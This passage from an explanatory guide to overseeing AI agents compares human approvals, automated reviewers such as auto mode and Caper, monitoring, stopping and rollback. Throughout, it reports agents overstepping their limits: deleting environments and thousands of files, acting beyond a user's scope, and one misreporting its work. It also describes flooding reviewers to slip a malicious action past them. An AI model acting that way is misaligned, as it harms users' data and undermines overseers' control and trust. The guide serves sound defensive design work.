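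Amazon called the interruption brief and extremely limited, and said that no customers had contacted it about it. It blamed user error in the form of a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual action. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting. The newspaper's report of a second outage is harder to assess, because Amazon said that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false", but a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

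The two sides disagree more about the cause than about the events. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. But giving an agent an operator's permissions also lets it choose drastic solutions that most operators would hesitate to use. It is unclear whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned off Kiro's requests for permission. Either way, those requests would have gone to the engineer using Kiro.

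Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production. This is sensible, but narrower permissions would be more reliable, because a reviewer can also approve a mistake. Under Podala Narasimha's table, the agent couldn't have deleted anything in production, even with approval.

Approval rules came up again in March 2026, when Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week (Roytburg, 2026). According to press accounts summarised by Fortune (2026), junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It said none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

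NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, described a different policy. For 90 days, engineers would need two reviewers and written documentation for changes to about 335 critical retail systems. This may be compatible with Amazon's denial if the rule covered every change, whether or not engineers had used AI.

For critical systems, a rule that covers every change also seems better than one limited to AI-written code. The engineer who relied on the outdated wiki got advice from an AI tool but didn't deploy AI-written code, so the narrower rule wouldn't have applied. With a general rule, reviewers also don't have to work out how much of a change came from an AI.

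The same documents attributed an outage on 5 March, with 6.3 million lost orders, to a production change that somebody had deployed without formal approval. Because a second reviewer can't check a change that never reaches them, the deployment software should refuse any change without a recorded approval, just as the retailer's gateway holds a credit until someone approves it.

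## How well do human approvals work?

In a large controlled study, people who approved an AI agent's actions one at a time missed most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic published the study in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with automated review by a separate model or program.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not why. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

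Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The drop suggests approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the poor results, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

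The 13.6% figure may not apply to other workplaces. The testers worked in an environment made for the study, where a bad approval couldn't damage anything of theirs. A developer protecting a live customer database would probably read more carefully. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the result supports a change that makes the product more convenient.

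Anthropic's usage data come from real work, but they are harder to interpret. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Careful users could also approve that many, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more informative. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but they suggest that people read the plans and have opinions about them.

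Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them, and 20.6% that they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is higher.

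### People catch more when they expect trouble

Two other studies found much better results. The developer behind scalex.dev made a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. In Yan's 113-person study, people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 had to approve or deny every action.

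| Study | Share of requests that people should have blocked | Share of those that people did block |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One request in each session | 13.6% |
| scalex.dev's players | About 34% | About two-thirds |
| Yan's participants who approved every action | 39% | 59.6% |

The studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. But players in the game were told to look for threats, and about one in three commands was a threat, so it is unsurprising that they stayed alert.

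Developers gain little from this kind of suspicion in real work. Suppose a player catches two-thirds of the threats and wrongly blocks one safe command in five. In the game, about 63% of that player's refusals would be correct. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, about one refusal in 300 would be correct, and a developer who was wrong that often would soon stop refusing commands. The game's players already blocked many harmless commands. For example, 45% refused to let the agent delete old build files, a routine task for developers.

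### Why rules set in advance did worse

A second group in Yan's study, who wrote rules in advance, blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). This happened even though people can set rules before they are tired or busy, which should avoid some of these problems.

The main reason is that most of their rules were set to "ask", which left the decision to the participants when the prompt appeared. The assistant had 245 chances to overreach in this group, and "ask" rules turned 199 of them into prompts. Participants approved 66.8% of those, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed every action. For example, 61% of those asked let the assistant buy travel insurance that the task didn't call for, compared with 35% in the other group.

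Yan's data don't show why people who had asked to be consulted then approved more. They may have felt that the rule was already protecting them. Participants in all the groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so an organisation can't treat that feeling as evidence that its approvals work. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 unauthorised actions they covered.

Participants in a third group sometimes overrode correct warnings. A model allowed eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven unauthorised actions, and participants approved 46% of them. If the software had refused all ten instead of passing them on, it would have stopped every unauthorised action but also delayed three legitimate ones.

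### What a permission prompt leaves out

Even someone who reads every prompt carefully may not have enough information to judge it. In the scalex.dev game, the most commonly missed threat was "npm run analyze". This command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze", and that script might measure a program's size or send data to a stranger. The game displayed the suspicious script just above the prompt, but 64.7% of players approved the command. Players missed the three commands of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data.

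Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, found similar problems outside games. They collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, such as by overwriting, deleting or leaking them. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80, actions ran without a prompt, for instance because the user had turned prompts off. In 31, the prompt didn't reveal what the command would do. Some reports involved both.

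People rarely publish a report when a prompt prevents an accident, so these counts can't show how often approvals work. They do point to a problem that tests of prompts tend to miss. Anthropic's testers had to answer each request, but most of the 105 cases involved people who no longer received requests. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to opt out of them. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off.

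Reviewers can put in more effort and still miss defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the results but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A manager therefore learns little about the quality of a review by asking reviewers how sure they are.

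### How more requests can make a system less safe

When a reviewer's attention is limited, asking for more approvals can let more harmful actions through. Suppose an agent attempts 200 actions in a day, ten of them dangerous. If software sends the reviewer only the 20 it ranks riskiest, and those include eight of the dangerous ones, a reviewer who catches 60% of the dangerous actions they see will stop about five. If it sends all 200, the reviewer may tire so much that the catch rate falls to 15%, which would stop only one or two.

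This depends on how well the software ranks the actions. If the top 20 included only two of the dangerous ones, the reviewer would stop about one, and sending the reviewer every action would work slightly better.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a formal version of this argument. The model gives each reviewer a capacity, which is the number of requests they can answer before they begin to tire. Up to that point they catch every dangerous action. After it:

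**chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (requests answered − capacity)**

The chance of catching a dangerous action never falls below 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests would catch 60% of dangerous actions after 45 requests and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the formula to 125 sample actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous ones still got through. When the policy sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy sent 72% of the actions to the reviewer.

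An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by flooding the reviewer with requests. In Turan's simulation, the attacker hides one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. If the software asks for approval of 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeds 40% of the time. If it asks for approval of only 26%, the reviewer is still fresh and the attack fails, although about 100 harmless actions are enough to start to tire the reviewer.

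Turan assumed the model's fatigue curve rather than measuring it on people, and the finding that too many requests reduce safety follows largely from that assumption. Anthropic's study supports the idea that attention declines, but its testers were far from perfect at the start. The study also didn't test whether people who received fewer requests would catch more dangerous actions overall. The model is a good reason to run that experiment, but its 64% is not a sound target.

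### How accurate are automated reviewers?

Automated reviewers don't get tired, but they make their own mistakes. Claude Code lets an agent read files and edit those in its project without review. It sends riskier actions, including most shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), to a classifier model. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

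Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports three tests of an early version of auto mode. That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Because there were so few real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could be from about 9% to 30%.

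In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" wants a tidier set of proposed code changes, but hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

Later results look better. In August, Anthropic reported that it had strengthened auto mode after the safety company Apollo Research attacked it with invented examples. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and auto mode improved on examples that Anthropic had never seen.

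Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the controlled study, because people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

As discussed earlier, Anthropic found that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. The automated reviewer probably contributed little to this result. Without a reviewer, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so 720 attempts would produce less than one success on average.

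The same test provides better evidence for automated review in a rival product, OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 69%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the reviewer as a separate agent that decides whether an action may cross the sandbox boundary. The results suggest that a reviewer helps most when the underlying model is easier to fool, but they aren't a fair comparison of the two companies, because Anthropic commissioned the test and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

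Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study.

### When the reviewer doesn't know the rules

Miss rates were much higher in independent tests where users' instructions were ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on AmPermBench, 128 software tasks in which the user's goal is clear but the limits are not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the task's intended scope, partly because its classifier never checks file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that were out of scope and blocked 31.9% of those that were allowed.

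The tasks are deliberately difficult, so these figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. It's also debatable whether the classifier was at fault. In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks on Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code for *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. The three reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions, respectively. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read.

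In one task, for example, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of project tickets. The benchmark's answer key allows the agent to delete only that user's files, but the request doesn't mention this limit. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files too, and the reviewer approves. A human reviewer who saw only the request might well approve the deletion too.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating which files or services the agent could change. On the 143 recorded actions, the miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The reviewers also wrongly blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

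Replacing the reviewer with a more powerful model helped much less. It didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from ten out of 24 to one, but only because the new model refused to answer at the reasoning stage, which the product treats as a block.

This helps an organisation with a partly governed system, because it can write a clear scope much sooner than it can build a better reviewer. The improvement may be smaller in practice. Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so the sentences were complete and correct, but a real team will forget some rules. Even when given the rules, Codex's reviewer approved some actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because the possible damage seemed small or reversible.

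### Judging what a command does

Like the game's players, automated reviewers can miss harm because the text of a command doesn't reveal its effects. "make clean" usually deletes temporary files, but a project's settings can make it delete the source code too.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a way around this. Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot before each command, then runs the command in a sandbox with no network access. It then gives a reviewer model a short report of what changed, which files the command read and whether the command tried to connect to anything. If the reviewer blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

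The test used 102 tasks in which a normal-looking command secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command, so a reviewer couldn't do well by blocking everything.

| Reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's reviewer without the report of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
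| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, the reviewer prevented a lot of harm but also blocked most of the harmless tasks. With it, the reviewer could distinguish harmful tasks from harmless ones. On a separate benchmark of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper.

Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the set of 102 tasks. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so these aren't the miss rates of Anthropic's own product. Caper can't take back an email or a payment, and a malicious program might behave well until it leaves the sandbox. Researchers have since reported other weaknesses in automated reviewers, so the published miss rates for these reviewers may be too low for determined attackers.

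### Designing approvals for people who miss things

An organisation should start by reducing the number of approval requests, preferably by restricting what the agent can do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut its permission prompts by 84%. OpenAI advises Codex users who get too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first. It recommends allowing narrow commands, such as one that runs a project's tests, rather than broad ones that would let the agent run any program.

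The remaining rules should settle as many cases as possible. At the retailer, the gateway can grant a credit that meets all five rules, or refuse an address change, without asking anyone. Yan suggests that software could learn from repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as always allowing messages to one recipient. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. The retailer should have someone check a sample of past approvals before turning them into a rule.

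When a person must decide, asking about a whole plan or an observed effect seems better than asking about a single command. Zhong and colleagues propose holding an agent's file changes in a temporary area until the user reviews them together. In their tests, agents that could inspect and undo their own changes corrected hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. Wu and colleagues found that agents often failed to undo the damage themselves, so the user's final review matters.

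Adding a routine human check after an automated reviewer may achieve little. In Anthropic's study, people blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. A person is more useful when they can get information the software lacks, such as whether a customer really spoke to a manager, and have time to do so. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

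The retailer can test its reviewers by occasionally planting a request they should refuse, such as a credit for an order that arrived on time. The gateway would block the planted credit even if the reviewer approved it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes further measures, including rotating reviewers between tasks, flagging low-quality approvals, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the output they approve.

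Whether an approval is worthwhile depends on the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch. If they catch half, as assumed earlier, a $2 review of an action with a 0.1% chance of harm is worthwhile for losses above $4,000. If they catch only 13.6%, the threshold rises to about $14,700. An action that could lose $50,000 would still justify the review, which would prevent $6.80 of expected harm for $2. But $43.20 of expected harm would remain, so the retailer should first try to reduce the possible loss or keep the agent from taking the action at all.

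## How is a system watched and stopped?

Reviewers miss some harmful actions, and the retailer's agent takes most of its actions without review. Monitoring has to find the harmful ones afterwards, preferably while there are few of them. Then a person or a program has to stop the agent.

### What to record

Suppose a customer complains in March that the agent refused a credit in January for a parcel that was a week late. To find out why, staff need six things:

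| Record | Why staff need it |
|---|---|
| Version of the model, instructions and rules | Somebody may have changed them since January |
| Instruction, here the customer's message | It may have been ambiguous, or contained injected text |
| Data read, as they stood at that moment | The carrier may have corrected the delivery date later |
| Tool call, with its exact arguments | The agent may never have requested the credit |
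| Approval, by a rule or a person | The gateway may have refused a reasonable request |
| Result, including the reply to the customer | The agent may have promised a credit that then failed |

Podala Narasimha recommends linking the request, model call, tool call, system action and approval in a single trace. In practice, this means giving each entry the same reference number. Without that number, staff have to match several logs by time, which fails when two customers write in the same minute.

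The gateway should write this record, because an agent's own account can be wrong, as Jason Lemkin found with Replit's agent. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends tamper-evident traces, which show whether anyone has altered them. The agent's credential shouldn't allow it to edit or delete the record.

### Early signs and outcomes

Some signals appear before anyone has suffered a loss, including refused permissions, use of an unusual tool, rising volume, and disagreement between reviewers about the same action. Many of these signals have harmless causes. A burst of refused requests could come from an attack or from a developer renaming a tool.

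Complaints, reversed credits and financial losses are better evidence of harm, but they come later and give a skewed picture. A customer who receives too large a credit has no reason to complain, and one who struggles to write in English may give up after the first refusal.

The best field evidence on detection times comes from *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), which studied 150 production incidents from open-source projects and companies. About half were silent failures, in which the system passed its health checks while producing wrong output. These took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In one case, a scheduled job changed how a search index encoded its documents, and the system wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days before a user complained. The true average for silent failures is probably longer, because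 the study could include only failures that somebody eventually noticed.

Other studies also find that people often notice problems that monitors miss. In 19 of the 36 public incidents in *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), no alert fired, and an audit, a manual review or a complaint revealed the problem. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Those data end in February 2024, and monitors may have improved since. But *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, still finds only weak evidence that many approaches work. It recommends that researchers report detection delay and alert precision, the share of alerts that flag real problems.

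Watching only for attackers would also miss a growing share of incidents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists 199 incidents involving agents. Those with no attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in January to October 2026, while attacks rose from 50 to 59. More reporting may explain part of the increase.

### Thresholds, samples and targeted review

An alert threshold needs a baseline, which is a record of normal behaviour. One of the Microsoft monitors raised a high-severity incident if more than 4% of calls failed within an hour. That threshold suits a service with thousands of calls. The parcel agent takes about six actions per working hour, so one failed lookup would be a 17% failure rate. For a small pilot, it is better to set the alert at a number of failures over a longer period, such as five in a day.

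A new system's baseline can also include its faults. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes 220 runs of an unfinished system for checking audit documents, using synthetic files. The system applied an invoice template to every document, whatever its type, which produced about 46 warnings per run. When the researchers planted errors in the files, the warnings looked the same. Similarly, if the parcel agent has treated some customers unfairly since its first day, a threshold based on its own history will never reveal the problem, so the retailer still needs the test that compares groups of customers.

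Random samples can reveal problems that nobody suspected and give a fair estimate of the error rate, but they usually miss rare failures. Targeted review concentrates on risky cases, such as large credits or disputed deliveries. It finds more mistakes per hour of work, but only the kinds that someone thought to look for, and its results can't be used to estimate the overall error rate.

Some problems, such as one person claiming credits from several accounts, are visible only across many records. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that periodic reviews of pooled logs can find failures that real-time filters may miss.

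### How long a random sample takes

Suppose a larger retailer's agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 0.2% are harmful, and perfect reviewers read a random 5%. The average wait for the first discovery is:

**days = 1 ÷ (actions per day × share harmful × share reviewed)**

This gives 1 ÷ (1,000 × 0.002 × 0.05) = 10 days. The agent takes two harmful actions a day, so the first one that reviewers find is, on average, the twentieth it has taken. If they read half of all actions, they find a harmful one after about a day, and it is on average the second it has taken.

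The wait can also be much longer than average. With a 5% sample, reviewers have about a 1 in 20 chance of finding nothing in 30 days, by which time the agent has taken 60 harmful actions.

Heavy review at the start costs less than it appears to. Under either plan, staff read an average of 500 actions before they find the first harmful one, which costs $1,000 at $2 each. If they read half of the actions, they finish this work in one day instead of ten. If staff can fix the cause immediately, the earlier discovery prevents about 18 harmful actions at no extra cost per discovery. The retailer can then review less as evidence accumulates.

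A 5% sample is almost useless for a small pilot. The parcel agent takes 1,000 actions a month, of which perhaps five are harmful, so reviewers would wait four months on average to find one. The retailer should probably read everything in the first month, about 45 actions per working day. This would cost far more than the expected harm, but that estimate is a guess and leaves out unfair treatment, which reading the refusals could reveal.

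Real reviewers also miss some of the harmful actions they read. If they recognise only half, the ten days become twenty. In interviews and tests with 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me*, participants accepted plausible output without checking it thoroughly, and realised this only in retrospect. Reviewing after the event does have one advantage over approval, because the reviewer can see what happened next, such as whether the parcel arrived.

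A model can help choose which actions staff read. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, detected 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of the other cases. At those rates, it would flag about 53 of the 1,000 daily actions, one of them harmful. Staff who read the flagged actions would find about ten times as many harmful ones as staff who read 53 at random.

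But the judge's results varied greatly by type of failure. It detected all 21 cases in which an agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which the information the agent was using had become corrupted. The retailer should therefore keep a random sample as well, or it could mistake failures the judge missed for good behaviour.

### Stopping the agent in steps

People can't be relied on to notice every problem in time. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents work, and relied on rough cues such as an unusually long run. Some failures are also too fast for anyone to stop. In one alleged case, Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. OpenAI's *Control Room* can halt a model on the company's research systems within 35 seconds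 of a decision to intervene, but an agent deleting files at that rate would remove about 16,000 in 35 seconds.

Software should therefore trigger some responses automatically. The table lists six, from mildest to most drastic, with triggers the retailer might choose.

| Response | What the agent can still do | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Everything, but no more than five actions an hour | 15 actions in an hour |
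| Return to read-only | Look up orders and explain delays, but not grant credits | $250 of credits in a day |
| Require approval for everything | Only what a person allows, including replies | Reviewers reverse three of the last 20 credits |
| Suspend | Nothing new, so staff answer the customers | The gateway can't write to its log, or the underlying model changes |
| Revoke credentials | Nothing, even if part of it is still running | A reply contains another customer's address |
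| Roll back | Run as an earlier version, once staff have repaired the damage | Errors rise after an update |

The retailer doesn't have to go through these in order. After a leaked address, it should suspend the agent and revoke its credentials immediately. Requiring approval for everything would be a poor response to an attack, because reviewers miss too much, but it suits a moderate rise in errors at low volume, when a person has time to read each request properly.

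Suspending an agent can leave work half done. The agent may have issued a credit without telling the customer, or scheduled a message that another program will still send. The gateway should list unfinished tasks and cancel any actions still waiting to run, so that staff can take over.

A circuit breaker is a program that cuts off a component when its failures pass a threshold. Paul and Nandy set theirs at five failures in 30 seconds. On their six-part test system, it reduced the average number of components a fault reached from 3.8 to 0.4. They also recommend measuring the quality of the output, because most AI failures still return a normal success code.

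Their breaker stays open for only 30 seconds, which suits a tool that is briefly overloaded. After a data leak, the agent should stay off until someone has investigated. The retailer also needs a limit on total spending, because a slow fault may never reach five failures in 30 seconds. In one of the 150 incidents, an agent system kept retrying a failed request and ran up $2,400 in fees in a weekend. The retailer's $300 monthly cap on model fees would have stopped it much sooner.

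### Who may restart it

Anyone who handles the agent's conversations should be able to stop it, since an unnecessary stop usually does little harm. Restarting it needs more care, because the customer service manager has a queue of customers and a strong reason to restart the agent before anyone understands the failure.

AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* is a useful model for restarts, although it covers changes to agents. For high-risk changes, such as greater autonomy or a new model, AWS recommends automated tests followed by approval from several people, including a technical lead and the business owner. At the retailer, a throttle could lift automatically after an hour. The customer service manager could restore credits after a read-only period. After a suspension, the manager and a senior engineer should both have to approve the restart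 and record the cause and what they changed. If they can't find the cause, the agent could return without the ability to grant credits.

### Why rollback is hard

Rolling back software is common and often quick. Microsoft engineers used it to resolve 15.2% of the serious generative AI incidents that Yan and colleagues examined. But restoring last week's version of the parcel agent doesn't retrieve the emails that this week's version sent. *Revisable by Design* (2026) likewise says that an agent's own context can always be rolled back, but its changes to the outside world can be only partly reversed.

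*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring something exactly. The organisation must have a full record of the earlier state. The person or program doing the repair must be able to write that state back without help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. The retailer can restore an internal note that the agent edited, but it can't fully undo a message with a wrong delivery date if the customer stayed at home to wait for the parcel.

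Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read, they put 115 in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts, and only 75 of the 148 ratings given by a reviewer who worked with AI suggestions matched them. When he disagreed, he usually judged the tool's effects harder to reverse. Still, the count suggests that an organisation shouldn't assume it can undo what its agent does.

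Restoring a full backup can destroy other people's work. In tests with text files, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and a second writer change it afterwards. Restoring the original file removed both changes. Merging the versions saved the second writer's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits had to wait for a person. At the retailer, if the agent corrupts some orders on Monday and staff restore Sunday's database on Wednesday, they lose two days of genuine orders. It is safer to reverse the agent's changes one at a time, using the log.

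Stored memories are harder still to correct, because one bad memory can affect many later decisions. Suppose the retailer lets the agent keep notes, and a customer's mistaken remark leads it to record that the carrier's tracking runs two days behind. The agent then tells 40 customers to wait another two days. Deleting the note prevents new mistakes, but those customers still have the wrong advice. Restoring an old backup could also bring the note back.

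*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that researchers covered rollback less than any other stage of a memory's life. It proposes that every action carry a reference to the records that justified it. The retailer could then search for the bad note, find the 40 replies and write to those customers.

The agent shouldn't be left to repair its own damage. In two of the incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, the agent caused the harm while trying to recover from an error. Fixed recovery steps are safer, though they take time. In tests of *AIR* (2026), a system for handling agents' incidents, containment and recovery typically took about as long as the agent's original run.

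### Rehearsing a stop

AWS advises testing rollback every quarter. A six-month pilot should have its first rehearsal before it starts, and another after any major change. The retailer can use its separate database of invented orders:

1. An engineer makes the agent grant ten wrong credits and send ten wrong messages. A colleague then edits some of the same orders.
2. Staff who don't know the details wait for the alert. They record how long it takes to arrive, and how many more actions the agent completes before it stops.
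3. They try the agent's old credentials, which every system should now reject.
4. Using only the log, they list the affected orders and customers.
5. They reverse the credits, check that the colleague's edits have survived, and draft corrections to the customers.

If the staff find only eight of the ten messages, the log is incomplete, and it is much better to learn this from invented customers than from real ones. The rehearsal should include restoring a backup that the agent's credentials can't reach. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season and months of work.

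### The cost of monitoring

False alarms are the most obvious drawback. With the judge described above, the larger retailer's staff would read about 52 harmless actions a day to find one harmful one, at a cost of roughly $38,000 a year. They might also start to skim, as people do with approval requests. At Microsoft, 11.0% of the generative AI incidents that monitors reported were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for other cloud services, and investigating them delayed work on real incidents.

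Sorting warnings by severity reduces the number that people must review. The monitors that Boston and colleagues tested produced 10,453 warnings, and fixed rules sent only 243 of them to people. But 220 of those 243 had the same trivial cause, which was that the test counted hidden files created by macOS as missing documents. A team should therefore group repeated warnings and fix their common cause rather than investigate each one.

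Monitoring also creates a store of sensitive data. The retailer's log would hold addresses, complaints and perhaps customers' accounts of their illnesses in one place, often for longer than the retailer needs them. Qi and colleagues recommend redacting logs and minimising the personal data in them. For example, the main log could hold an order number instead of an address, and a reference to the customer's message instead of its text. The retailer could keep the messages in a separate store that few people can open, and delete them after a fixed period without altering the tamper-evident log.

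Deleting the messages protects privacy, but if the retailer deletes them too early, it can't check whether the agent refused people who write in broken English. A reasonable compromise is to keep the messages until the independent test is finished, then delete all but the few needed for open complaints.

The log also records how quickly each reviewer answers, how often they refuse, and whether they caught the fake requests planted to test them. A manager could use these figures to rank staff, who might then refuse harmless requests to look careful. The retailer should tell reviewers what it records and use the results to improve the review process, for instance by reducing the number of requests. It should also decide before the pilot whether anyone may use these figures in a performance review, because staff will find it hard to object once the data exist.

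## When is a system ready for the next stage?

Interim controls are temporary, so somebody eventually has to decide whether to relax them. That decision is a release gate, which settles whether a whole system, rather than a single action, may go ahead. Teams often combine or skip stages, but the full path usually looks like this:

| Stage | What the system does | What its owner can learn for the first time |
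|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Answers stored cases with known right answers | Whether it handles familiar cases correctly |
| Sandbox | Takes actions on copies of the real tools | Whether it uses tools properly, and what it does after an error or an attack |
| Shadow mode | Works on live inputs, while nobody acts on its outputs | Whether today's inputs resemble the test cases |
| Advice only | Shows its outputs to people, who decide | Whether the advice improves their decisions |
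| Action with approval | Carries out actions that a person has allowed | Whether the actions work in the real systems, and what they set off |
| Limited independent action | Acts alone on a small share of cases | What the approvals were hiding, and how outsiders respond |
| Production | Handles every case within its scope | Rare failures, overload and slow changes |

Limited independent action is usually a canary release, in which an organisation first tries a new version on a small share of users or traffic.

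A system doesn't have to reach the final stage. A tool that drafts replies for staff can stay at "advice only" permanently. An agent can also be at different stages for different tasks. For example, it might pay simple refunds on its own but need approval for damage claims.

Shadow mode works best for a model that gives a single answer, such as one that reads a scan. It is less informative about an agent whose work takes several steps. If the agent's first step is to ask the customer for a photo, nobody sends the request, so no photo arrives and the trial of that case ends.

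Nobody sees the outputs in shadow mode, so a later stage has to test how people respond to them. *TRIAGE* (2026), which covers assessing medical AI, lists harms to look for, including overloaded staff and automation bias (the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily).

### The CAGE-1 readiness levels

Sure (2026), in *CAGE-1*, proposes five readiness levels for companies' AI agents. They match the usual path fairly well:

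| CAGE-1 level | What the agent may do | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Experimental | Work in a sandbox, without production access, sensitive data or tools that change anything | Offline tests and sandbox |
| 1, Assisted | Retrieve and summarise approved information | Advice only |
| 2, Supervised | Prepare actions for a person to approve | Action with approval |
| 3, Controlled | Carry out limited actions within set authority, policy and monitoring | Limited independent action |
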